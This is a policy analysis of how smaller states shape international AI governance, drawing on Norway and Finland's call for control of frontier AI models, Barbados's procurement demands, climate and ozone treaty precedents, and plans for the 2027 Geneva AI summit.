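A chair usually writes the first draft, decides which disputes get more time, and judges when a text is ready. In forums with a rotating chair, a small member gets its turn without competing for it. Norway will chair Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation in 2027, and its digital minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, has announced that frontier AI safety will be the main priority, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). The group could agree on a position before the UN Dialogue in May and the Geneva summit in June, but it has no power over companies in California or Hangzhou.

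The Dialogue's first co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, had no text to negotiate, so UN talks on cybersecurity are a better test of what a chair can achieve. Singapore's ambassador Burhan Gafoor chaired them from 2021 to 2025, while Russia and the United States were barely cooperating on anything else. All UN members could take part, and decisions required consensus. Member states set up a directory of officials whom governments can contact during a cyber incident. This helps small ministries more than large ones, because they are less likely to know whom to call in another capital. In July 2025, member states also agreed on a permanent UN forum on cybersecurity.

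However, Gafoor got these results by leaving out what the large powers would not accept. Russia wanted a binding treaty and Western governments did not. Developing countries wanted a fund for capacity-building, and the group put off deciding on it. A chair can find proposals that everyone will tolerate, but a chair from a small state has nothing to offer a large one in return for a concession.

### Acting as a bloc

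In theory, states can gain more by refusing together than by refusing alone, and Caribbean politicians make a similar argument about speaking together. Andrew Wheatley, the Jamaican minister responsible for technology, told parliamentarians in September that one position from CARICOM, the Caribbean Community, carries "a good deal more" weight than 15 separate ones. Jamaica Information Service's *Caribbean Countries Encouraged to Pursue Coordinated Approach to Governance of AI* (2026) also reports his complaint that many speech systems do not adequately recognise Caribbean English and Creole. In Bridgetown, Vukosi Marivate of the UN's scientific panel said that models work much worse, and may be less safe, in languages including African ones and Caribbean creoles. A task force recommended a common AI policy for the region in July, but the region has not yet adopted one.

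Singapore founded the Forum of Small States at the UN in 1992, and the forum now has 108 members, more than half of the UN. In September 2024 Singapore and Rwanda published an *AI Playbook for Small States* through the forum's digital programme. It collects members' experience of introducing and governing AI with little money and few specialists, and ministries can use it without waiting for negotiations to succeed. But the forum is informal and does not bargain as a bloc, and its members want different things. Singapore leads joint safety tests, while some other members have no AI specialists.

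The African Union is closer to a common programme. In July 2024 its ministers endorsed a continental AI strategy that combines skills, data, computing power and investment with measures against risk. The AU's Peace and Security Council has asked for a common African position on AI in security matters, which would cover subjects that the UN Dialogue's mandate excludes. At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, African governments also backed a proposal for a $60 billion Africa AI Fund, twenty times the Bridgetown target.

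These positions have had some effect on texts, since the Paris statement acknowledged the AU's strategy. But African governments have not signed as a bloc, and those that signed in New Delhi were mostly not the ones that signed in Shanghai. The strategy's breadth may be part of the problem, because a developer state can welcome it without agreeing to any particular demand.

### The call by Norway and Finland

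Norway and Finland gathered a bloc around a single issue, the control of frontier AI models. On 21 September 2026 the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Leaders from 20 states and the European Commission signed first, and by 20 November the number of states had risen to 32.

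Norway and Finland ask companies for mandatory testing before release, with independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks. They ask governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to trusted evaluation. Their boldest request is for UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a certain capability threshold. According to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre compared the institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

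The first 20 states to sign included members of both camps. Kenya and South Africa belong to WAICO, Australia and Singapore belong to Pax Silica, and Kazakhstan belongs to both. Four of the ten countries in Bletchley's testing group also signed. But the first 20 included no low-income countries and none from Latin America or the Caribbean. The initiative began with the governments of rich countries with small populations, and it put frontier risk first, as Britain had done at Bletchley.

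Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the call is not binding, specifies no thresholds and creates no agency. The United States, China, Britain and France were missing from the first list. The German campaign group AlgorithmWatch objects to the whole approach. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a global agreement would take years while companies carried on, and that the EU and the United States could already make developers liable under existing law.

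Spielkamp is right about the delay, but Norway, Kenya and Singapore can't apply his remedy to American companies by themselves. A call lets them find out, with little effort, who else would support an institution. Finland's minister Lulu Ranne said the next meeting, the Bridgetown summit, had heeded the call, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*, and Mottley reported that participants had urged support for an initiative to keep frontier models under human control.

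### What the island states won on climate

The Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS) is the best-known example of small states changing the aim of a global agreement. It formed in 1990 and has 39 members, including Barbados. For years, most large emitters had discussed limiting global warming to 2°C. AOSIS and other vulnerable countries demanded a limit of 1.5°C because rising seas and dying reefs would make some of the islands very hard to live on at 2°C.

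AOSIS at first failed to get the 1.5°C goal it wanted. At Copenhagen in 2009, a few leaders, including those of the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa, negotiated an accord that used 2°C. Tuvalu and several other countries objected when the full conference saw it, so the conference took note of the accord without adopting it. AOSIS got a promise that governments would review the goal by 2015 and consider 1.5°C. The scientists and officials in that review concluded that 2°C was not a safe limit.

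In Paris in 2015, Tony de Brum, the foreign minister of the Marshall Islands, helped assemble a coalition of island states, other developing countries and the EU, which the United States joined in the last days of the talks. The Paris Agreement commits governments to hold warming "well below" 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. The Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS) had wanted a firmer commitment to 1.5°C, but it did get that figure into a treaty that the largest emitters signed.

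The Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS) did not get binding cuts in each country's emissions, since governments choose their own targets under the Paris Agreement. The islands had also sought redress for damage they could no longer prevent. They won a separate article on this, but the decision adopted with the treaty rules out using that article as a basis for liability or compensation. Governments agreed to a fund for such damage only in 2022, 31 years after Vanuatu first proposed a compensation scheme on behalf of AOSIS, and pledges have been small. The year 2024 was the first calendar year more than 1.5°C warmer than pre-industrial times, and this November's climate conference ended without agreement on an overarching outcome, as CBC Barbados' *Guterres commends Barbados for punching above its weight globally* notes.

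The 1.5°C goal still influenced climate policy. Governments in Paris asked for a scientific report on it, and the report, published in 2018, showed that carbon dioxide emissions would have to reach net zero around 2050 to meet that goal. Many governments and companies then set dates for reaching net zero. Projected warming has fallen since 2015, though much of that is due to cheap solar panels.

Smaller states have no AI target equivalent to the 1.5°C warming limit that the Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS) campaigned for. The nearest candidate is a capability threshold above which developers would have to accept outside testing, but nobody has agreed on one, and a model's abilities are harder to measure than temperature. AOSIS also negotiated in a forum that worked by consensus, on a problem to which almost every country contributes. In AI, the two leading developer states can reach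 an understanding without smaller states such as Barbados.

The review after Copenhagen is probably the most useful part of the precedent. The islands had too little power to win in 2009, so they settled for having a body of scientists review their question at a set date. The UN's AI panel could do something similar. The day before the Bridgetown summit, the panel published a report on capacity-building. According to ABC Color's *Guterres advierte del aumento en "riesgos" de la IA* (2026), the report shows how countries are improving their ability to check that AI systems are safe in different languages and cultures.

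### Setting conditions as a buyer

Mottley's most specific demand in Bridgetown was about the conditions for selling AI to a country. She agreed that an AI laboratory should pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados, and that her government should be able to cut off access to the laboratory's models in an emergency.

Such a switch is fairly simple for a model that runs on the seller's computers. The contract would require the company to refuse requests from Barbadian accounts when the government asked. The seller can't switch off an open-weight model that someone has already downloaded, so the government would have to find the machines running it. A condition of sale also wouldn't help if the agent attacking the bank belonged to a customer in another country. Barbados would then need a rule on liability and a way to enforce it against a foreign company.

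Smaller states also have little bargaining power. If a company refused Barbados's terms, Barbados would lose access to the model, and the company would lose a market of only 280,000 people. Macron made a similar demand from a much stronger position, saying in his message that companies should have to agree to the principles of his Paris Call for AI Security to get access to markets. If the EU adopted that condition, developers that refused would risk losing about 450 million potential users, and smaller countries could copy the terms. Smaller states can also buy together, as the Eastern Caribbean islands have done with medicines since the 1980s. Someone would still have to write the contract, however, and participants in Geneva said that developing countries need help with procurement standards, according to eTrade for all.

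Barbados has already helped spread one contract term. After it defaulted on its debts in 2018, it negotiated new bonds that let it postpone payments after a natural disaster, as Grenada had done a few years earlier. Mottley then campaigned for other lenders to offer the same, and in 2023 the World Bank announced similar pauses for countries hit by disasters. However, Barbados's creditors had a reason to negotiate because they had already lent their money and wanted some of it back. An AI company that has not yet sold anything to Barbados can refuse the deal, and no known contract yet includes the off switch.

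### Subjects or conduct?

There is good evidence that smaller states have changed which subjects are discussed. Barbados devoted half of a safety summit to access and languages, and Norway and Finland put an international institution for frontier AI on the agenda during the UN's main week of diplomacy.

There is much less evidence that developer states or companies behave differently as a result. The clearest change is a small one: on 12 November Britain and Norway agreed to explore sharing methods for testing AI and knowledge of advanced models' risks, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They also want their international initiatives to reinforce each other. Norway may learn more about frontier models through this agreement than through its call, although the two countries are close allies and might have cooperated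 anyway.

Developer states have also offered help. KIOS's *China's Xi calls for step up of global effort in AI* (2026) reports that China promised 30 countries access to its AI weather-warning system in July. The Emirati money for Africa is larger than anything pledged in Bridgetown. Such offers use the giver's resources but don't restrict what its companies may build, and China had its own reasons to be generous because it was recruiting members for WAICO at the time.

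Companies have made their most visible promises to large states. Eleven AI leaders had signed Macron's Paris Call by the time of the Bridgetown summit. In September, executives convened by Trump signed an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. But people at AI companies also influenced smaller states. Støre said that he and Stubb acted because such people had voiced concern about their own systems. Without those warnings, the two governments might have found far fewer signatories.

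The United States has meanwhile won support for a rival programme. Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* reports that all G20 members endorsed the American "Carolina Principles" at a meeting in North Carolina in September. The principles urge governments to avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI. Four G20 members, Australia, Canada, Germany and Türkiye, also signed the call to explore a new international institution. They could argue that the principles concern national regulators, or that exploring an institution is not the same as creating one. G20 leaders are due to adopt the principles formally in Florida this month, which gives those four governments an early chance to clarify their position.

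## Ways to arrange a forum, and what each costs

When a host adds a subject to the agenda, as Barbados did with access and languages, the next host can drop it. Permanent rules on who drafts, who votes and who pays would be harder to undo, but they would take more time, cost more money, or make developer states less willing to take part.

### Small groups or early inclusion

One argument for a small group is that if most of the risk comes from AI models made in a handful of countries, an agreement among those countries would deal with most of it. A small group can also agree faster, because 16 governments form only 120 pairs that might disagree, while 193 form more than 18,000. UN members do shorten their talks by negotiating in blocs. A small group can also insist that members send people who know the subject. And its members can speak more frankly. A government whose company had lost control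 of an AI agent would probably tell ten allies what went wrong before it told the whole UN.

Small groups can also write rules that others adopt later. Adan's *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, a post for the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives the example of the global minimum tax on companies, which the OECD and G20 discussed first and which eventually expanded to more than 130 countries. But Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan and Sri Lanka declined to join the 2021 tax deal, and two years later African states led a successful campaign for separate tax negotiations at the UN, partly because they felt they had too little say at the OECD.

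Adan, writing shortly before the Bletchley summit, thinks policymakers in rich countries underrate the arguments for including poorer ones early. One of her arguments is that AI abilities spread as they get cheaper, so rules will eventually need the cooperation of governments that had no part in writing them. For example, software that helps to design biological weapons may need little computing power, and if one country fails to stop its publication, people everywhere can obtain it. She argues that governments that take part from the start are more likely to stay committed, and that they can object to how the problem is framed before that framing becomes fixed.

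Her evidence for this is weaker than her argument. She cites two agreements led by rich countries, the Multilateral Agreement on Investment and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, and suggests that they failed because exclusion created mistrust. But France pulled out of the investment talks in 1998, and the European Parliament rejected the counterfeiting agreement in 2012. Opposition inside the rich countries defeated both agreements, so they mainly show that a closed negotiation can lose public support in its own member countries.

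Adan also warned that China would fill the gap if Western countries left others out. The founding of WAICO less than three years later fits that warning, even if most of its members had other reasons to join. She pointed out that many poorer countries have dealt with AI problems that rich ones seldom meet, and Kenya's fraud tasks for the safety institute network are a good later example. Finally, she argued that people everywhere live with the effects of these systems, so their governments should have a say in the rules. This fairness argument is the only one of hers that would still hold if inclusion made agreements slower and no more durable.

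The two cases partly concern different tasks. Speed matters most in an emergency, and early inclusion for rules that many governments will have to enforce years later. Adan accepts that developed countries or great powers sometimes need to talk alone.

### The two-track proposal

Before the Paris summit, a memo by Velasco and colleagues described how the AI summits could run with a core group on advanced AI (Track 1) and a wider group on AI in the public interest (Track 2). It suggests sixteen possible members for Track 1: Australia, Canada, China, the European Union, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States.

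China and India are both on the list, which would close the largest gap in the safety institute network. No African or Latin American country is, not even Kenya, which belongs to that network. The leading AI companies would take part in Track 1 too, perhaps as observers. (Two of the memo's thirty authors worked at Google DeepMind.)

Only Track 1 members could bid to host a summit or vote on the bids. They would choose each host two years ahead, rotating between regions where possible. The previous, current and next hosts would form a "troika" to plan three summits together, and a committee of Track 1 members would maintain a multi-year roadmap and set the agenda on advanced AI. The host would choose the topics for Track 2 and invite countries to it, though the committee could propose some of the countries. Each host would have the final say over what its summit produces, but the memo recommends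 focusing any political declaration on Track 1.

Under these rules Switzerland could not have bid for the 2027 summit, because it isn't on the list. The regional rotation would never reach Africa or Latin America unless the membership changed.

Velasco and colleagues give several reasons for the split. No other forum deals specifically with the most capable systems, and a smaller group is more likely to agree on something concrete about them. Countries with fewer resources already take part in global institutions that discuss AI more broadly, so the summits do not need to duplicate those institutions. They acknowledge that a selected membership could look elitist, and propose reviewing the criteria periodically and keeping in regular contact with the UN. They also note that individual authors do not necessarily agree with every recommendation, which may explain how Adan could sign the memo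 after warning against excluding the Global South from the discussions that matter most.

#### What smaller states would miss

The proposal would leave most smaller states outside the decisions that carry the greatest risk for them. Suppose Track 1 let companies publish a powerful model once it had passed a test for biological weapons, without testing it for fraud. Criminals in Nairobi could download the model as soon as it was published, but Kenya would have had no part in the decision because its delegation would be in Track 2, discussing subjects such as AI for farmers. If Track 1 instead banned the publication of powerful models, Kenyan institutes might lose the only ones they can run on their own terms.

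Smaller states were already outside the inner group at Bletchley and Seoul, so the proposal would take little from them at first. It might even help small ministries, which would know the host and main themes years in advance. The greater harm would come from making the division permanent. A host can now invite every country to its main discussion on safety, but under the memo's rules it would need the other Track 1 members to agree. Singapore would be in Track 1, so the exclusion would fall mainly on poor countries and less on small ones as such.

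### Three other arrangements

Governments could instead let every state take part, give each region seats in a small core, or let a small core write drafts that all states can amend. In AI, the last option exists only as a rough design, so some of its entries in the table depend on choices its founders would have to make.

| Arrangement | Who proposes | Who can block | Who pays | If a developer state refuses |
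|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two tracks | Track 1 members on advanced AI; the host on public benefit | In practice, a Track 1 member whose signature the others need | The host; the memo leaves open who funds permanent staff | The others can go ahead, but its models stay outside the agreement |
| Universal membership | Any state, though a chair usually writes the draft | Any state under consensus; no single state under majority voting | All members through the UN budget, plus voluntary donors | A majority can adopt a text, but can't bind that state |
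| Regional seats in a small core | Core members | Under the ozone fund's rule, four of the seven members in either group | Richer members, who also cover poorer members' travel | Inside the core it needs allies to block; outside, its models stay uncovered |
| Small core, open amendments | The core writes the draft; any state can propose changes | Depends on who votes on the changes | The core pays for drafting; every ministry pays for its own reading and legal advice | It can reject the amended text and keep to the original with its allies |

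Universal membership is the fairest arrangement but also the slowest. The UN Dialogue meets for only two days a year, and even that may not continue. Participants in a July discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise pointed out that it has a mandate for only one more meeting. Majority voting stops a state whose companies develop AI from vetoing decisions, as the vote on the panel's members showed, but it can't make those companies test their models.

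#### Regional seats

A fund for protecting the ozone layer has used regional seats since the 1990s. Its executive committee has seven members from developed countries and seven from developing countries, and each group chooses its own members. The Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference of the Executive Committee* allocates two of the developing countries' seats to Africa, two to Asia and the Pacific, and two to Latin America and the Caribbean. The seventh seat rotates among these regions and a fourth, Eastern Europe and Central Asia. The chair alternates between the two groups every year, and the fund pays the travel costs of members from developing countries.

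The committee tries to decide by consensus. If that fails, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes and a majority within each group. When all fourteen members vote, it needs ten votes, including at least four from each group. Any five members can therefore block a decision, and so can any four from the same group. According to the Multilateral Fund, the members in 2025 included China, the United States, Togo and Lesotho. The vice-chair was a delegate from Lesotho, which has little more than two million people.

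At its third meeting, the committee rejected every work programme submitted by the agencies running its projects, because the plans were confusing and overlapped (DeSombre 2000, *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*). But the committee decides how to spend money, while all the treaty's members decide which chemicals to restrict, so it is a better model for the proposed Global Fund for AI than for a body that sets limits on frontier models.

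A regional seat helps a smaller state only if the country holding it represents its neighbours' views. African governments differ a good deal on AI, as their signatures in New Delhi and Shanghai showed. Nigeria, South Africa and Egypt could all claim a permanent seat, which might leave Togo or Lesotho with no more say in the drafting than before. Rotating the seats would prevent this, but each newcomer would have to learn a technical subject quickly.

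#### Drafts that everyone can amend

If other countries could amend a core group's proposals, the group would lose much of the kind of power that the school board has over voters in Romer and Rosenthal's model. It would therefore probably grant a right to amend only if it needed those countries' signatures, as the two superpowers did for the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Much would depend on who votes on the amendments. If only the core does, other governments are merely consulted. If every state has an equal vote, countries with no AI companies may rewrite the rules for developer states' companies. Under the ozone treaty, members can tighten existing limits with a two-thirds majority that includes most developed and most developing countries, and after six months the change binds even those that voted against it. An AI forum could adopt a similar compromise by requiring a majority of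 developer states and a majority of the others.

Amendments also take time. The UN panel found that the length of software tasks AI agents can manage doubles roughly every four to seven months, so a two-month round of amendments would last between a quarter and a half of one doubling period. That delay would be too long in an emergency, but it matters less for an annual summit, because about two or three doublings already happen between meetings.

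### The Montreal Protocol

No voting rule can make a state that develops AI accept limits it doesn't want. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, brought in reluctant states by changing what they would gain by joining and lose by staying out.

The treaty gave poorer countries the same targets as rich ones, but ten years longer to meet them. The delay applied to developing countries that used less than 300 grams of the chemicals per person a year, a group that included China, India, Brazil and Indonesia. Forty-five states and the European Community signed at first, but China and India refused.

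*Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Pfluger, 2010) explains their refusal. Developed countries had less than a quarter of the world's population but consumed 88% of its chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main group of these chemicals, used in refrigerators and spray cans. China and India thought the countries responsible should pay for the change. India also feared becoming dependent on substitutes that only foreign companies could make, a worry similar to Pakistan's about gatekeeping in AI. Other governments had to take the refusal seriously because growth in four countries (China, India, Indonesia and Brazil) could have doubled CFC production from its 1986 level, even if all four had kept to the treaty.

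#### The bargain of 1990

In London in June 1990, the treaty's members agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries would pay the extra costs of switching to safer chemicals. They also strengthened the duty to transfer technology and agreed that rich countries would stop using CFCs altogether. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Pfluger dates both signatures to June 1990, but the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that India's environment minister, Maneka Gandhi, only promised to urge her government to join, a day after a similar Chinese announcement.

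China had sent observers to a UN working group on ozone as early as 1986. Attendance had not been enough to win its agreement, and it apparently took the money and technology to do so.

Membership then grew quickly, with seventeen countries joining in about a year, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*. The treaty had 170 members by September 1999, in DeSombre's count, and now has 198 (197 states and the EU), according to the encyclopedia article *Montreal Protocol*. The fund doesn't account for all of this growth, because the treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside it. These restrictions were meant to stop factories from moving to those countries (Centre for Public Impact, *The Montreal Protocol*). In the earlier model's terms, the trade limits raised what a state lost by staying out, and the fund was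 a side payment.

Smaller states gained from a concession they could not have won alone, as in the two-state illustration. Nobody would have created a fund to keep Lesotho or Togo from making CFCs, but both can apply to the one that China and India demanded. By its committee's 75th meeting, in 2015, the fund had approved work worth more than $3.0 billion, about as much as the Bridgetown summit asked for in initial pledges to an AI fund.

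#### How far the comparison holds

DeSombre called the treaty remarkable and particular. It covered specific man-made chemicals with a limited range of uses, and scientists could settle the main questions fairly quickly. American manufacturers, including DuPont, came to support international rules because they expected strict American ones anyway and hoped to sell the substitutes. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have also asked for international standards, but their products have no harmless substitute, and the US government opposes a global regulator.

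In the ozone talks, the countries that refused were still catching up, and money could persuade them. In AI, the most damaging refusals would come from the United States and China, which don't need a capacity-building fund. Such a fund would mostly attract states whose absence does little harm to safety today. If Adan is right that AI abilities will spread, their absence will do more harm later, so paying for their cooperation now could be sensible.

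Giving some countries more time to comply, as the ozone treaty did, would work only partly for AI. Ten more years of CFCs did more damage to the ozone layer, but the damage built up gradually and governments could tighten the limits as they learned more. A single release of a dangerous model could do great harm, whichever country it came from. A delay would suit duties such as setting up a national testing body or reporting incidents, but would be much riskier for a ban on releasing certain models.

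The costs are also harder to define for AI than for ozone. The ozone fund paid "agreed incremental costs", such as the cost of converting a refrigerator factory, which an accountant can estimate. Nobody has a comparable way to estimate what a country loses if a safety rule slows its AI industry.

### Geneva in 2027

Switzerland will host the next AI summit on 21 and 22 June 2027, seven weeks after the UN Dialogue meets in New York. At the Indian summit in February 2026, the Swiss ambassador promised that Switzerland would develop the focus of the next one with all countries and act only as a facilitator (Schneider 2026, *From New Delhi to Geneva*). The ambassador also promised that Switzerland would help communities with few resources find out which forum is discussing what, and where to speak up.

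By July the Swiss government had chosen two priorities for the summit: AI as a source of prosperity for all, and its trustworthy, responsible and safe use. The motto is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to the federal communications office (OFCOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027*, 2026). The government's delegate is Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the particle physics laboratory CERN. The priorities are broad enough to cover almost any AI issue. In October President Guy Parmelin said that Switzerland was still refining the themes (The Tribune's *President Guy Parmelin hails India's leadership at AI Impact Summit 2026*), so smaller states may still have time to influence them.

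Swissinfo's *Le sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* reports that Switzerland wants the participation of everyone in AI, including developing countries, to be one of the summit's main questions. A series of preparatory events called "Road to Geneva" is open to governments, businesses, researchers and civil society, and organisers can announce their own events on the summit's website. The Swiss government estimates that the main event will cost about CHF 6 million and says that sponsors will have no influence on the agenda or the political results.

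An open series of events doesn't ensure that anyone uses what the participants say. ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026), a consultation report sent to the Swiss government in April, calls for work in several languages before the summit and for openness about how the organisers set the agenda and select participants. At one official event in Bengaluru this week, Indian and Swiss participants discussed computing power, data-sharing and energy use in data centres (IANS's *India, Switzerland look at closer ties on AI infrastructure*). India can get such a meeting because Switzerland regards it as a key partner. A smaller state would probably have to rely on the general consultations.

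Parts of what the two-track memo proposes are happening without a formal decision. Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* reports that Switzerland has promised continuity with India and intends to work with the United Arab Emirates, the host for 2028. The three countries resemble the proposed troika, and governments have had more than two years' notice of the Emirati summit. NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* reports that Switzerland also wants to set up stable processes for international dialogue. Switzerland hasn't, however, proposed a closed first track.

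The summit will take place back-to-back with the ITU's AI for Good meeting, so a small delegation could attend both on one trip. It would still need visas and have to pay for a stay in one of the world's most expensive cities, and Alanoca and Okolo have asked the organisers to support the participants who need it most. The Swiss announcements do not specify who will be invited, when governments will see a draft, or whether Switzerland will pay for anyone's travel. Travel would be the easiest of these to settle, because bringing one expert from each of the two dozen or so low-income countries, at CHF 5,000 a person, would take about 2% of the estimated budget.
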